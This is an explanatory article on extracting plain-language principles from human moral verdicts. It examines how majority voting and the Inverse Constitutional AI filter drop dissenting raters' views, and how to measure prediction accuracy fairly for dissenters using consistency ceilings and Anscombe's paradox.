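# Group-level and individual-level principles for predicting dissenting moral verdicts

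## What are group-level and individual-level principles, and who counts as a dissenter?

In language model research, a principle is a general rule in plain language meant to explain or predict many separate judgments, such as "A person should not deceive a partner about money." A large language model can read a collection of human judgments and write such rules. Group-level principles come from the judgments of one group, such as an age group or people who tend to judge alike, while individual-level principles come from the judgments of one person. The simplest procedure pools everyone's judgments, and it is an open question whether the resulting rules fit people who often disagree with the rest.

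Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, collected 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. The writer of one post was a millionaire and had not told their partner. Suppose ten people read the post and each judges whether the writer was at fault, without seeing the others' answers. Eight say no and two say yes.

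Each of the ten is a rater, or annotator, meaning a person (or a model standing in for one) who judges cases one by one. Each answer is a moral verdict, a judgment that an act in a described case is right, wrong or acceptable. A majority vote turns the ten verdicts into the single label "not at fault" and discards the count. Chen and colleagues instead measure controversy as the share of verdicts on the smaller side, which runs from 0 to 0.5 and would be 0.2 here. Their 54,827 verdicts, at least fifty per dilemma, are moral verdicts in the full sense, whereas much of the other research on disagreement deals with hate speech, toxicity or the quality of chatbot answers.

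It matters that the ten answer alone, because verdicts from people who have already seen how others voted partly reflect those votes. Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 2,159 people judged dilemmas from the collection, and some of them then saw what share of the forum had disagreed with their verdict. Those participants changed sides or lost confidence in 15.9% of responses, compared with 5.3% in the control group.

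### Principles for everyone, for a group and for one person

Pooled principles come from all raters' judgments, often after a majority vote has reduced each case to one label. Group principles come from the judgments of one demographic group or one cluster of raters with similar past verdicts. Individual principles come from one rater's judgments. At every level, the result is a constitution, a short list of principles that a language model is given to judge cases by.

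Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, gave the task a formal statement. Among all lists *c* of at most *n* principles, find the one that maximises

agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)),

where *p*ₒ stands for the raters' original choices and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices that a language model *M* makes when it follows *c*. Their algorithm has a model propose rules that would explain single choices and then keeps the rules that help to reproduce the data. The choices in question were chat preferences (which of two chatbot answers a rater liked better) and not moral verdicts.

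Researchers can test a principle's predictions only on verdicts they did not use to write it. Suppose one of the two raters who blamed the millionaire has judged twenty dilemmas. A researcher extracts principles from fifteen of her verdicts and holds out the other five. The accuracy of the principles is the share of held-out verdicts they predict correctly. Agreement with the first fifteen is much weaker evidence, because a sufficiently specific list of principles can reproduce almost any verdicts used to write it.

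Findeis and colleagues extracted principles at the pooled, group and individual levels, but only tested the pooled principles on comparisons not used to extract them. For the pooled run, they took majority votes of four raters, extracted principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. They had 30 and 80 comparisons for two regional groups, and 9 and 12 for two individual users, too few to set any aside for testing. Each user's constitution fitted that user's choices but transferred poorly to the other's. This gives some reason to think individual differences can be put into words, but it is not yet evidence that three principles drawn from nine of a user's choices would predict the tenth.

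A constitution also gives no verdict by itself. It needs an executor, the model or rule that turns a list of principles into a verdict on a new case. Suppose the list contains "partners should be honest with each other about money" and "people may keep their finances private until they share a household". Both apply to the millionaire but support opposite verdicts, so the executor has to settle which one prevails. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the choice of executor matters, again with chat preferences. They compared two executors on the same principles, a language model that read the whole list and a plain majority vote among the principles that applied. The two gave the same answer 73.4% of the time. The language model matched 64.5% of the raters' held-out choices and the majority vote matched 60.7%,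 where guessing would match 50%. If a researcher tests pooled principles with one executor and individual principles with another, part of any difference may come from the executors.

### Dissenting verdicts and dissenting raters

The two raters who blamed the millionaire each gave a dissenting verdict, meaning one that differs from the majority's on that case. Whether either is also a dissenting rater depends on her verdicts on other cases.

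Call them Maria and Joan, and suppose both judged the same twenty dilemmas. Maria sided with the majority on every case except the millionaire, so her majority agreement, the share of her verdicts that match the majority verdict, is 19 out of 20, or 95%. Joan sided with the majority on twelve cases, or 60%, and seven of her eight departures concern something that one person kept from a partner or relative. Joan is a dissenting rater and Maria is not, although they gave the same answer on the millionaire. Joan's departures also have enough in common that one could try to write down the rule behind them, while Maria's single departure would fit almost any rule.

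*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) counts a vote as dissenting when it differs from the majority of the *other four* raters. Its five raters decided whether tweets about vaccination and immigration contained an argument with an unstated part, which is a question of interpretation, not morals. On a three-to-two split, each of the two raters on the smaller side dissents from a three-to-one majority, while each of the three on the larger side faces an even split and so has no majority to dissent from. When the other four were unanimous, even the most frequent dissenter voted against them only 16.5% of the time, and the most conformist rater did so 1.4% of the time.

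*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score for dissent. A rater's score on an item is the share of the other raters who answered differently, and her overall score is the average over all the items she judged. On the millionaire case, Maria and Joan each score 8/9, and each of the other eight raters scores 2/9. The score is higher when fewer raters share the dissenter's answer. A lone dissenter would score 1 and one of four dissenters would score 6/9, whereas a count of mismatches with the majority would be the same for both.

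Raters who seldom dissent can still supply most of the dissenting verdicts in a dataset because they outnumber frequent dissenters. If nine raters each disagree with the majority in 10 of 100 cases and a tenth rater disagrees in 40, the nine account for 90 of the 130 dissenting verdicts. A method's accuracy on dissenting verdicts therefore cannot be inferred from its accuracy on dissenting raters, or vice versa.

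Dissenting raters are not always rare. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared each rater's labels with the majority label in eight tasks on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 raters scored below 0.3. They note that a low score may simply mean that the rater misunderstood the task or labelled carelessly, so 27 is not a count of raters with unusual views.

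### Mistakes, ambiguous questions and differences of values

The same eight-to-two split can have several causes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes operational failure (a mistake in doing the task), policy ambiguity (an ambiguous question) and value pluralism (a real difference of values).

Maria may have skimmed the post and mistakenly thought that the writer had hidden debts, in which case she would change her answer on a second reading. Mistakes and changes of mind are common enough to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

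Raters may also disagree because the question was ambiguous. "At fault" can mean that the writer did something wrong, or only that the writer's conduct caused the quarrel. A rater who thinks the secrecy was permissible but sees that it started the quarrel will answer no under the first reading and yes under the second. The post may also leave out information, such as how long the couple had been together. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls this "impossibility" and distinguishes it from true ambiguity, because the case lacks the information needed to decide, whereas in true ambiguity the instructions lack it. Either way, raters who hold identical moral views give different verdicts because they are answering different questions.

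Joan, by contrast, dissents because she holds that partners owe each other the truth about money, while the eight hold that savings are a private matter until marriage. She read the post carefully, knows the couple had been together for two years, and understands "at fault" as the other raters do.

Joan's case is the only one in which a majority vote overrules a moral view. Maria would withdraw her verdict herself, so she loses nothing when it is outvoted. The rater who read the question differently was answering a different question from everyone else, and she and the eight would agree on both questions if the organiser asked them separately. Joan would give the same verdict after any amount of rereading and clarification. The label "not at fault" records the opposite of what she thinks, so principles extracted from such labels can't reflect her view.

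A raw count of dissenting labels can greatly overstate the number of opposed views. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters reviewed their disagreements. They had first chosen exactly the same answer on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement if they accepted them as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, usually a different interpretation of the comment. These results cover only toxicity labels, but there is no obvious reason why moral verdicts should be different.

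The boundary between ambiguity and values is blurred, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule often requires a normative choice. Suppose the organiser tells the raters that "at fault" includes failing to volunteer important information. This clarifies the wording, but it also comes close to deciding the case in Joan's favour.

Regular dissent does not settle the matter either, because a rater who reads the answer scale backwards will predictably dissent on nearly every case without holding any unusual beliefs. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore treat regularity as only a proxy for a stable perspective, and they add that an unusual vote is not necessarily a mistake.

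Keeping every rater's labels at least lets researchers examine these possibilities. Perspectivism is the practice of keeping all the labels and modelling each rater's separately instead of merging them. It does not guarantee that a model's predictions will reflect minority views. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports on three models that classified hateful and offensive posts. Where raters had disagreed, roughly 70% of the predictions matched the majority label, and only 30% matched any rater in the minority. One model had a separate component for each rater, but it merged the raters again by averaging the components' outputs into a prediction.

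### The central question

With the extraction method and the amount of data held fixed, how much does accuracy fall from majority raters to dissenters, and how much of that fall do individual principles recover? Write *A* for accuracy on held-out verdicts. Then

fall = *A*(pooled principles, majority raters) − *A*(pooled principles, dissenting raters)

share recovered = [*A*(individual principles, dissenting raters) − *A*(pooled principles, dissenting raters)] ÷ fall.

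If pooled principles reproduced the majority verdict perfectly on new cases, and Maria and Joan kept agreeing with the majority as often as before, the principles would be right about Maria 95% of the time and about Joan 60% of the time, a fall of 35 points. If principles derived from Joan's own verdicts were right about her 74% of the time, they would recover 14 of those 35 points, or 40%. If they were right less than 60% of the time, the share recovered would be negative, and the pooled principles would predict Joan's verdicts better than the ones derived from her own.

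To hold the amount of data fixed, if Joan's principles come from twenty verdicts, the pooled principles should also come from twenty, drawn from across the pool. Otherwise a pool of a hundred such raters supplies 2,000 verdicts against her twenty, and nobody can tell whether the pooled list did well because it was general or because it drew on a hundred times the material. The equal comparison isolates the effect of whose verdicts were used. It also needs the same executor on both sides, for the reason shown by Clifford and colleagues' figures. The unequal comparison is useful to a practitioner choosing which list to use today, because a real pool is always larger than one person.

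The closest large test suggests that accuracy does fall for dissenters. Lowmanstone and colleagues ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 English datasets, including some of judgments about social norms, and found larger errors for raters with higher disagreement scores. Squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement, on a scale where 1 is the square of the full rating range. The number of items a rater had labelled made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that dissenters are hard to predict only because there is too little data on them, though the study was correlational. The algorithms used patterns in the ratings and texts and didn't write principles, so the study doesn't show how far accuracy falls when the predictor is a list of plain-language rules, or whether giving Joan her own list would help.

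## How can one tell whether dissenters are predicted as well as the majority?

Average accuracy does not show how well a list of principles predicts dissenting verdicts. Suppose ten raters judge 100 yes-or-no cases and every case splits eight to two. Of their 1,000 verdicts, 800 match the majority and 200 dissent. A predictor that always returns the majority verdict scores 80% overall, but 100% on the majority verdicts and 0% on the dissenting ones.

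A very different predictor can reach the same average. Suppose the same two raters dissent on every case, and a predictor can give different raters different verdicts. If it is right about those two every time and about the other eight 75% of the time, its overall accuracy is also 80%. One can't tell from that average that it predicts the two dissenters far better than the majority.

Tests that compare predictions only with the majority label can't show how well dissenters are predicted, since a predictor that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated each rater's stable opinions and scored predictions against those. On a task of detecting toxic comments, ROC AUC fell from 0.95 under existing metrics to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification. These were toxicity labels, not moral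 verdicts, but the same arithmetic applies to any question that divides people.

### Why accuracy on dissenting votes is misleading

An obvious remedy is to report accuracy on dissenting votes separately. For a predictor that gives everyone the same verdict, as pooled principles do, that figure adds nothing. Suppose the predictor returns the majority verdict on a share *m* of the 100 cases. On each of those cases it is right about all eight majority votes and wrong about both dissenting votes. On every other case it is wrong about the eight and right about the two. Therefore

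accuracy on majority votes = *m*

accuracy on dissenting votes = 1 − *m*

overall accuracy = 0.8*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) = 0.2 + 0.6*m*.

Pooled principles that return the majority verdict on 90 of the 100 cases predict 10% of dissenting votes correctly, while a coin toss would predict 50%. To get one more dissenting vote right, they must get four more majority votes wrong. Pooled principles that predict the majority well can therefore be expected to score low on dissenting votes.

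The two accuracies are certain to add up to 1 only when all cases split in the same proportion. Suppose one case splits nine votes to one and another six to four, and a predictor returns the majority verdict on the first and the minority verdict on the second. It gets 9 of the 15 majority votes right (60%) and 4 of the 5 dissenting votes (80%). On any single case, though, a predictor that gives one answer for everyone is still wrong about one side.

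Individual principles don't have this limitation, because they can yield one verdict for Joan and another for Maria. Accuracy on dissenting votes is unfair to them for a different reason, because mistakes are concentrated among those votes. If Maria shares the majority's view on all 100 cases but accidentally gives a different verdict on five, those five are her only dissenting votes, and a predictor that matched her actual views perfectly would score 0% on them.

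### Scoring by rater

The fair test is to measure how often the principles correctly predict each rater's held-out verdicts, counting all of them and not only the dissenting ones. In the example with 200 dissenting votes, if the same two raters cast all 200, the majority predictor is always right about the other eight raters and never right about those two. If each of the ten raters cast twenty, the predictor is equally accurate for all ten, at 80%.

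A researcher also has to identify the dissenters on different cases from those used for scoring. If a hundred raters have identical moral views but each gives the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time, about thirteen of them will make four or more errors on a set of twenty cases, and so agree with the majority on 80% of the cases or fewer. If the researcher labels those thirteen dissenters and tests a majority predictor on the same twenty cases, its accuracy will be roughly 78% for them and 92% for the others, which looks like a failure to represent a minority. On twenty new cases, its accuracy would be 90% for both groups, because all the raters have the same views.

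In a small pool, the researcher should also compare each rater with the majority of the other raters, leaving out the rater's own vote, as Pastor and Oostdijk did. Otherwise a rater's vote can create the majority she then appears to agree with.

### The ceiling set by inconsistency

People sometimes answer the same moral question differently on different days, and this limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose a rater has a settled view on each case but flips her verdict at random with probability *e*. She gives the same answer twice if she expresses her view both times or flips it both times, so

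repeat rate = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

Suppose that each time a respondent is asked about a case, she has an independent probability *e* of giving the verdict opposite to her actual view. Even a predictor with perfect information about her views will be wrong whenever this happens. As long as *e* is below one half, no predictor's expected accuracy can exceed 1 − *e*. With *e* = 0.1, she gives the same verdict both times she is asked 82% of the time, and the maximum expected accuracy is 90%.

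The ceiling is higher than the repeat rate because a repeat test involves two answers that might be flipped, whereas a prediction involves only one. A researcher who has measured the repeat rate *r* can convert it:

ceiling = (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how consistently people answer moral questions by asking them which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, reordering the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 participants, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% of the time on three that divided the participants.

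These percentages are the share of answers that match the person's own more frequent choice, so they estimate the ceiling, 1 − *e*, not the repeat rate. If everyone flipped equally often, 86% would mean that people repeat themselves only about 76% of the time. The method slightly overestimates the ceiling because it identifies each person's usual answer from the same answers it then scores. Someone who tossed a coin twenty times would match her own more frequent result about 59% of the time, rather than 50%.

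Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often on comparisons with more trade-offs between the patients. That puts the ceiling between 80% and 94%. It is probably lower for an ordinary crowd of raters, because only 404 of the 1,410 people who began the study kept coming back and passed the attention checks.

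Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research on a different kind of moral question, the sacrificial dilemma, in which one person must die so that several others can live. In that research, 8–20% of participants switched sides when asked again. These are rates of change between two answers, and converting them gives ceilings of roughly 89–96%.

Treating answers as flipping at random is a simplification. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of the patients, and found that answers were less stable when those weights scored the two patients almost equally. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one comparison), and when a confirmation screen let them go back, they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Because stability depends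 on how close the comparison is, a researcher should measure *e* on cases about as hard as the test cases. A ceiling of 99% taken from easy comparisons would be much too high for the divisive ones, where most dissent occurs.

People can also change their minds for good. Someone who answers yes five times and then no five times matches her usual answer only 50% of the time, yet a predictor that noticed the change would be right from then on. Keswani and colleagues found signs of both kinds of instability. Some participants gradually relied on fewer features of the patients. This could reflect fatigue or a clearer view of what matters, and the researchers point out that one can't tell which from the choices alone. In three of four tests, models trained on one session's answers from the least stable participants made more errors as more questions went by. It is therefore best to collect the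 repeated verdicts at about the same time as the held-out ones.

### Careless raters who look like dissenters

Ruth, a hypothetical third rater, shares all of the majority's moral views but answers so carelessly that she flips 40% of her verdicts. She agrees with the majority 60% of the time, the same as Joan. Principles that reproduce the majority verdict therefore correctly predict 60% of each rater's verdicts.

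For Ruth, 60% accuracy is already the ceiling. If Joan flips only 10% of her verdicts, her ceiling is 90%, and better principles could predict her verdicts correctly up to 30 percentage points more often. Asking both to judge some cases again would tell them apart, since Joan would give the same verdict 82% of the time and Ruth 52%.

A repeat test also makes it possible to estimate how much a rater really disagrees with the majority. Let *d* be the share of cases on which her settled view differs from the majority verdict. She agrees with the majority when she shares its view and doesn't flip, or when she holds the opposite view and does. Her expected majority agreement is therefore

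*a* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) + *de*,

which gives

*d* = (1 − *e* − *a*) / (1 − 2*e*).

For Ruth, *d* is 0. For Joan it is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, so she holds a minority view on more than a third of the cases.

The numerator, 1 − *e* − *a*, is the distance between a perfect majority predictor's accuracy on a rater and her ceiling. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, apply the same idea to chat and summary preferences. They call the gap between a non-personalised model's performance and the user's own consistency the "room for personalization". They could not measure it properly for real people, because two of their three datasets contain simulated users who never contradict themselves, and they list the consistency of the human raters in the third as unknown. Datasets without repeated judgments are common, and in them nobody can tell a Ruth from a Joan by majority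 agreement alone.

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives some idea of how much inconsistency can affect prediction. They grouped participants by how stable their answers were and how stable the decision rules inferred from those answers were. When a separate model was trained on each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. For a model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. The individual models were more accurate in every group, and their advantage over the pooled model was 11 points larger for the stable people than for the unstable ones. This is roughly what one would expect if inconsistency limits how much individual modelling can improve accuracy.

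A correlation between disagreement and prediction error, like the one Lowmanstone and colleagues found, isn't enough to show that models neglect minority views. Careless raters could produce such a correlation even if everyone had the same values.

### Anscombe's paradox

The dissenters so far have been a minority of raters, but they can also be a majority. Elizabeth Anscombe's *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976) describes how a majority of people can each be on the losing side of most majority votes. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three issues. Here it is with raters and moral cases, where Y means that the rater judged the act acceptable and N that the rater did not.

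| Rater | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | N | N | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | N | Y | N | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | N | N | Y | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | |

Three of the five raters answer Y on each case, so the majority verdict is always Y. Yet raters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with it on two of the three cases. A predictor that always gives the majority verdict scores 60% on all fifteen verdicts, but 100% for raters 4 and 5 and 33% for the other three. If each rater voted for either the majority verdicts (YYY) or their opposite (NNN), choosing the list that matched more of her own verdicts, NNN would win by three votes to two.

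Raters 1, 2 and 3 aren't a faction either. Any two of them agree on only one case in three, so a list of principles written for the three would have the same difficulty as one written for all five.

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that more than half the raters can't dissent on more than half the cases if the majority's share, averaged over the cases, is at least three-fourths. For the paradox to arise, more than a quarter of all votes must be dissenting votes, but when majorities average three-fourths or more, at most a quarter are.

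The paradox is therefore impossible when every case splits eight to two, but a substantial bloc of dissenters is still possible. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes a generalised rule that covers any share of the voters, under which fewer dissenting votes are needed to put a smaller share in the minority on most cases. With ten raters and 100 cases split eight to two, there are 200 dissenting votes, and a rater needs at least 51 to dissent on most cases. Four such raters would need 204, so there can be at most three. There are three if two of the same three raters dissent on every case, in rotation, so that each disagrees with the majority on about 67 cases.

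The average majority in a moral dataset can be above or below three-fourths. In the larger kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, the more popular patient received 63%, 53% and 72% of the answers on the three divisive comparisons, an average of about 63%. The rule can't exclude the paradox for these comparisons, though this doesn't mean that the paradox occurred. Adding the three easy comparisons raises the average to 81%, which excludes it. Much of the research on disagreement selects controversial dilemmas, which makes it more likely that "dissenters" will be most of the people in the study.

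*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a proof that the paradox can't occur if voters are similar enough, with every pair differing on less than about 41% of the issues. It also notes that, unless the number of voters or issues is small, there is always some pattern of votes that produces the paradox, so having many raters doesn't rule it out.

### What a sound comparison would look like

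A fair comparison of Joan's own principles with pooled ones needs the same extractor, executor and limit on the number of principles for both. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, by contrast, the individual models were neural networks trained on 80% of one person's answers, while the pooled model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on half of everyone's. The lower error of the individual models may therefore come from the personal data or from the type of model.

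Equal numbers of labels can represent unequal numbers of judgments. If Joan's list comes from her verdicts on twenty cases and the pooled list comes from the majority labels on the same cases, both extractors get twenty labels. But with ten raters, the majority labels summarise 200 verdicts, and voting will have removed many accidental answers. A stricter test would use one verdict per case from a randomly chosen rater for the pooled list. It makes sense to run both versions.

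The researcher then needs two more scores on the same held-out verdicts. One is the executor's score with no principles, because a language model can often predict a common moral verdict without them. If the executor predicts Joan's verdicts correctly 58% of the time with no list and 60% with the pooled list, the pooled principles have added only two percentage points.

The other comes from another rater's principles. Suppose Joan's list predicts her verdicts correctly 74% of the time. If Maria's list predicts Joan's verdicts correctly 73% of the time, the improvement over the pooled list has little to do with Joan's particular views. It might occur because a list based on one person has fewer contradictions. The kidney data suggest that this control is demanding. Boerstler and colleagues trained statistical models on participants' answers and compared the models' predictions over every possible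 pair of patients. Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs on average, and models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80%. The difference probably understates how personal the decision rules were, because each same-person model used answers from a single session while the others used all of a person's sessions. Agreement between different people ranged from 50% to 96%, so a researcher should try the lists of several other raters.

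The results should then be broken down by how often raters agree with the majority, for example above 90%, between 75% and 90%, and so on. A single cut-off can leave out the people of interest. Dong and colleagues set theirs at 50%, so Joan, who agrees with the majority 60% of the time, would not count as a minority user. Each band also needs its own estimate of the ceiling, because the lowest bands will contain raters like Ruth as well as raters like Joan.

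With the ceiling in hand, one can calculate the share of the available improvement that individual principles achieve:

share of gap closed = [*A*(individual principles) − *A*(pooled principles)] ÷ [ceiling − *A*(pooled principles)].

For Joan this is (74 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 47%. The earlier measure gave 40%, because it divided the same 14 points by the 35-point fall from Maria's accuracy to Joan's. Even a perfect account of Joan's views would recover only 30 of those 35 points, since better principles can't fix her inconsistency. The new measure is less reliable for raters like Maria, whose gap is so small that a single verdict can greatly change the ratio. It is safer to divide the total gain across a whole band of raters by their total gap.

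The extractor will cause some of the gap between accuracy and the ceiling. Boerstler and colleagues simulated raters who always followed a fixed set of rules, and models trained on different sessions of the simulated answers still agreed only 89% of the time. Running the extractor on a simulated rater with known principles would show how much accuracy it loses even when the rater's answers are consistent.

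All of this requires many more verdicts per person than most datasets contain. With twenty held-out verdicts, an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 10 points, so Joan's 74% could easily be luck. Pooling twenty verdicts from each of twenty dissenters reduces the standard error to about 2 points if the verdicts are independent. The error is somewhat larger if the principles work much better for some dissenters than for others.

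## How do principles extracted from pooled judgments lose minority views?

Later methods for extracting principles mostly build on Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues tested on chat preferences. The algorithm searches for the list of at most *n* principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Because every choice counts equally, a list that gives all raters the same answer reproduces the most choices by matching the majority verdict each time, so even a perfect search would favour the majority.

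The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model reads one comparison at a time, with the chosen answer marked, and proposes rules of ten words or less that might explain the choice.
2. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard procedure called k-means sorts the rules into a fixed number of clusters.
3. The algorithm picks one rule at random from each cluster and drops the others.
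4. The language model applies each remaining rule to every comparison and records which answer the rule favours, or that the rule is not relevant.
5. The algorithm drops rules that do not help to reproduce the choices and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top *n*, usually five.

Running this on moral verdicts would only require replacing the choice between two answers with a choice between "at fault" and "not at fault".

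If a majority vote comes before the first step, the language model never receives Joan's verdict on the millionaire. If the votes stay separate and the cases split eight to two, a fifth of the choices the model tries to explain are dissenting, so the candidates will probably include Joan's rule that partners should not hide money from each other. The filter is more likely to remove her rule later.

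### What the filter does to a minority principle

Suppose a share *p* of the raters follow a principle, the principle applies to *N* votes, and the other raters always judge the opposite way. Then

correct predictions = *pN*

incorrect predictions = (1 − *p*)*N*

net score = *pN* − (1 − *p*)*N* = *N*(2*p* − 1).

The net score is negative whenever *p* is below one half, even if the minority always follows its principle. If two raters in ten share Joan's rule and it applies to 30 dilemmas, then *p* = 0.2 and *N* = 300. The rule predicts 60 votes correctly and 240 incorrectly, so its score is −180 and the algorithm drops it.

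The result is different if the other raters have no settled view. If their verdicts split at random, half of them match the rule by accident. The rule is then right about *pN* + (1 − *p*)*N*/2 votes and wrong about (1 − *p*)*N*/2, and the net score is roughly *pN*, or +60 in the example. More generally, if the others' verdicts match the rule with probability *q*, then

net score = *N*[2*p* + 2(1 − *p*)*q* − 1].

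| How often the other raters' verdicts match Joan's rule | Correct | Incorrect | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 240 | −180 |
| 37.5% of the time | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Half the time | 180 | 120 | +60 |

A score above zero means that more than half of the applicable votes match the rule. So a minority's principle can pass the filter only if the minority usually wins the vote on the cases that principle covers. In the bottom row, Joan and her ally would be on the winning side of most of the 30 dilemmas, so they would not be dissenters on those. The filter therefore removes the principles that set dissenters apart from the majority.

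Taking a majority vote first turns the 300 votes into 30 labels and makes both outcomes more extreme. If the other eight raters always oppose the rule, it matches none of the labels. If they vote at random, the two committed votes often decide the majority, and the rule matches about 75% of the labels (breaking ties at random), compared with 60% of the individual votes.

A principle with a positive score can still miss the list, because the ranking favors principles that are relevant to many comparisons. Findeis and colleagues tested some candidate rules on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by people from many countries. A rule preferring overly long answers was relevant to 96.9% of 7,490 comparisons and correct on 57.7% of those. A rule preferring numbered lists was correct on 71.6% of the comparisons it was relevant to, but those made up only 17.7% of the total. The net scores are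 about +1,120 and +570, so the less accurate but broader rule ranks higher. A minority principle that barely passes the filter is likely to lose its place on the list to broad rules like this one.

The same tests show that a rule can match many choices and still have a negative score. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two chatbot answers, a rule preferring the more concise and structured answer matched 42.9% of the choices to which it applied, or roughly 2,100, yet its net score was about −690. These choices may not come from a minority of people. The percentage and the pooled score would be the same whether 43% of users always preferred concise answers or every user preferred them 43% of the time.

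Removing the filter is not a solution. When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random draw from the clusters, agreement fell on all four datasets, in one case from 84% to 31%. The filter removes many bad guesses about why people chose as they did, but it also removes a correct account of Joan's verdicts.

### Rare principles and lost qualifications

The 10% cut removes principles that apply to few cases, however accurate they are. A rule about hiding money from a partner would be dropped if only 5 of 100 dilemmas involved it, even if it predicted every vote on those five. The cut has a sensible purpose, since accuracy on a handful of cases is weak evidence that a rule is reliable. In one of Findeis and colleagues' datasets, for example, a rule preferring answers that assign sole blame without context was right on about 80% of the comparisons it applied to, but it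 applied to only about five.

However, a fixed percentage cutoff does not loosen as the dataset grows. In PRISM, the algorithm would drop a rule relevant to 6% of comparisons, even though about 450 comparisons are plenty to test it. The cutoff also harms minorities more than the majority. When a narrow rule is missing from the list, a language model can often fill it in from its general knowledge of what people think if most people accept the rule, but is much less likely to if most people reject it.

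The ten-word limit on principles can remove qualifications before clustering. "Blame whoever hides money from a partner" has seven words, but adding "unless telling the partner would be dangerous" makes fourteen. A qualified version that fits the limit will probably land in the same cluster as the unqualified one, because both are about the same thing. If a cluster has nine unqualified versions and one qualified version, the random draw keeps the qualification one time in ten. Two groups of raters who agree on the rule but differ on its exceptions then end up with a single rule, usually without the exceptions.

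Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, criticise the random draw because it can pick a rule that misrepresents its cluster. Many candidate rules in their trial runs were too specific to be useful, including one that favoured answers engaging with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general rules and took the rule nearest the centre of each cluster. Accuracy on held-out chat preferences rose from 92% to 94% on synthetic data and from 71.2% to 73.8% on pairs with a clear difference in quality. It stayed at about 60.6% on ordinary comparisons of how harmless two answers were. The change may well make minority views more likely to be lost, because the rule nearest the centre is the most typical one. An unusual qualification that had a one-in-ten chance of being picked under the random draw now has almost none.

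### Looking through the discarded candidates

The algorithm's records keep the principles it drops in the last step, along with each one's prediction for every comparison. An auditor could search these records for minority principles. Findeis and colleagues searched for biases in chat preferences in a similar way. They generated 400 candidate principles and tested them on 1,000 comparisons, picked out suspicious ones by hand, including some that were rarely relevant, and tested those again on about 13,000 comparisons. To find subtler social and cultural biases, they recommend looking beyond the top principles to ones that predict particular subsets of the data well.

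To detect dissenters, it is natural to score each candidate rule separately on each rater's verdicts. Joan's rule scores −180 over all 300 votes, but if she always follows it, it correctly predicts all 30 of hers. A table of every candidate's accuracy for each rater would show this without further calls to the language model, provided that the dataset still records who cast each vote.

Such a search will also turn up many coincidences. With 400 candidate rules and 100 raters, there are 40,000 rule-rater pairs. If each rater has ten relevant verdicts and each rule has a 50% chance of matching each verdict, about 39 pairs will match perfectly by luck. The auditor therefore has to check promising matches on held-out verdicts.

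Failing to find a minority principle would be weak evidence that none exists, because step 3 drops most candidates before anyone tests them and different language models propose different rules from the same data. Clifford and colleagues ran the extraction on PRISM with two models. The two lists predicted held-out choices almost equally well (65.7% and 66.0%), but one emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while the other emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more.

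### Can a model follow unpopular principles?

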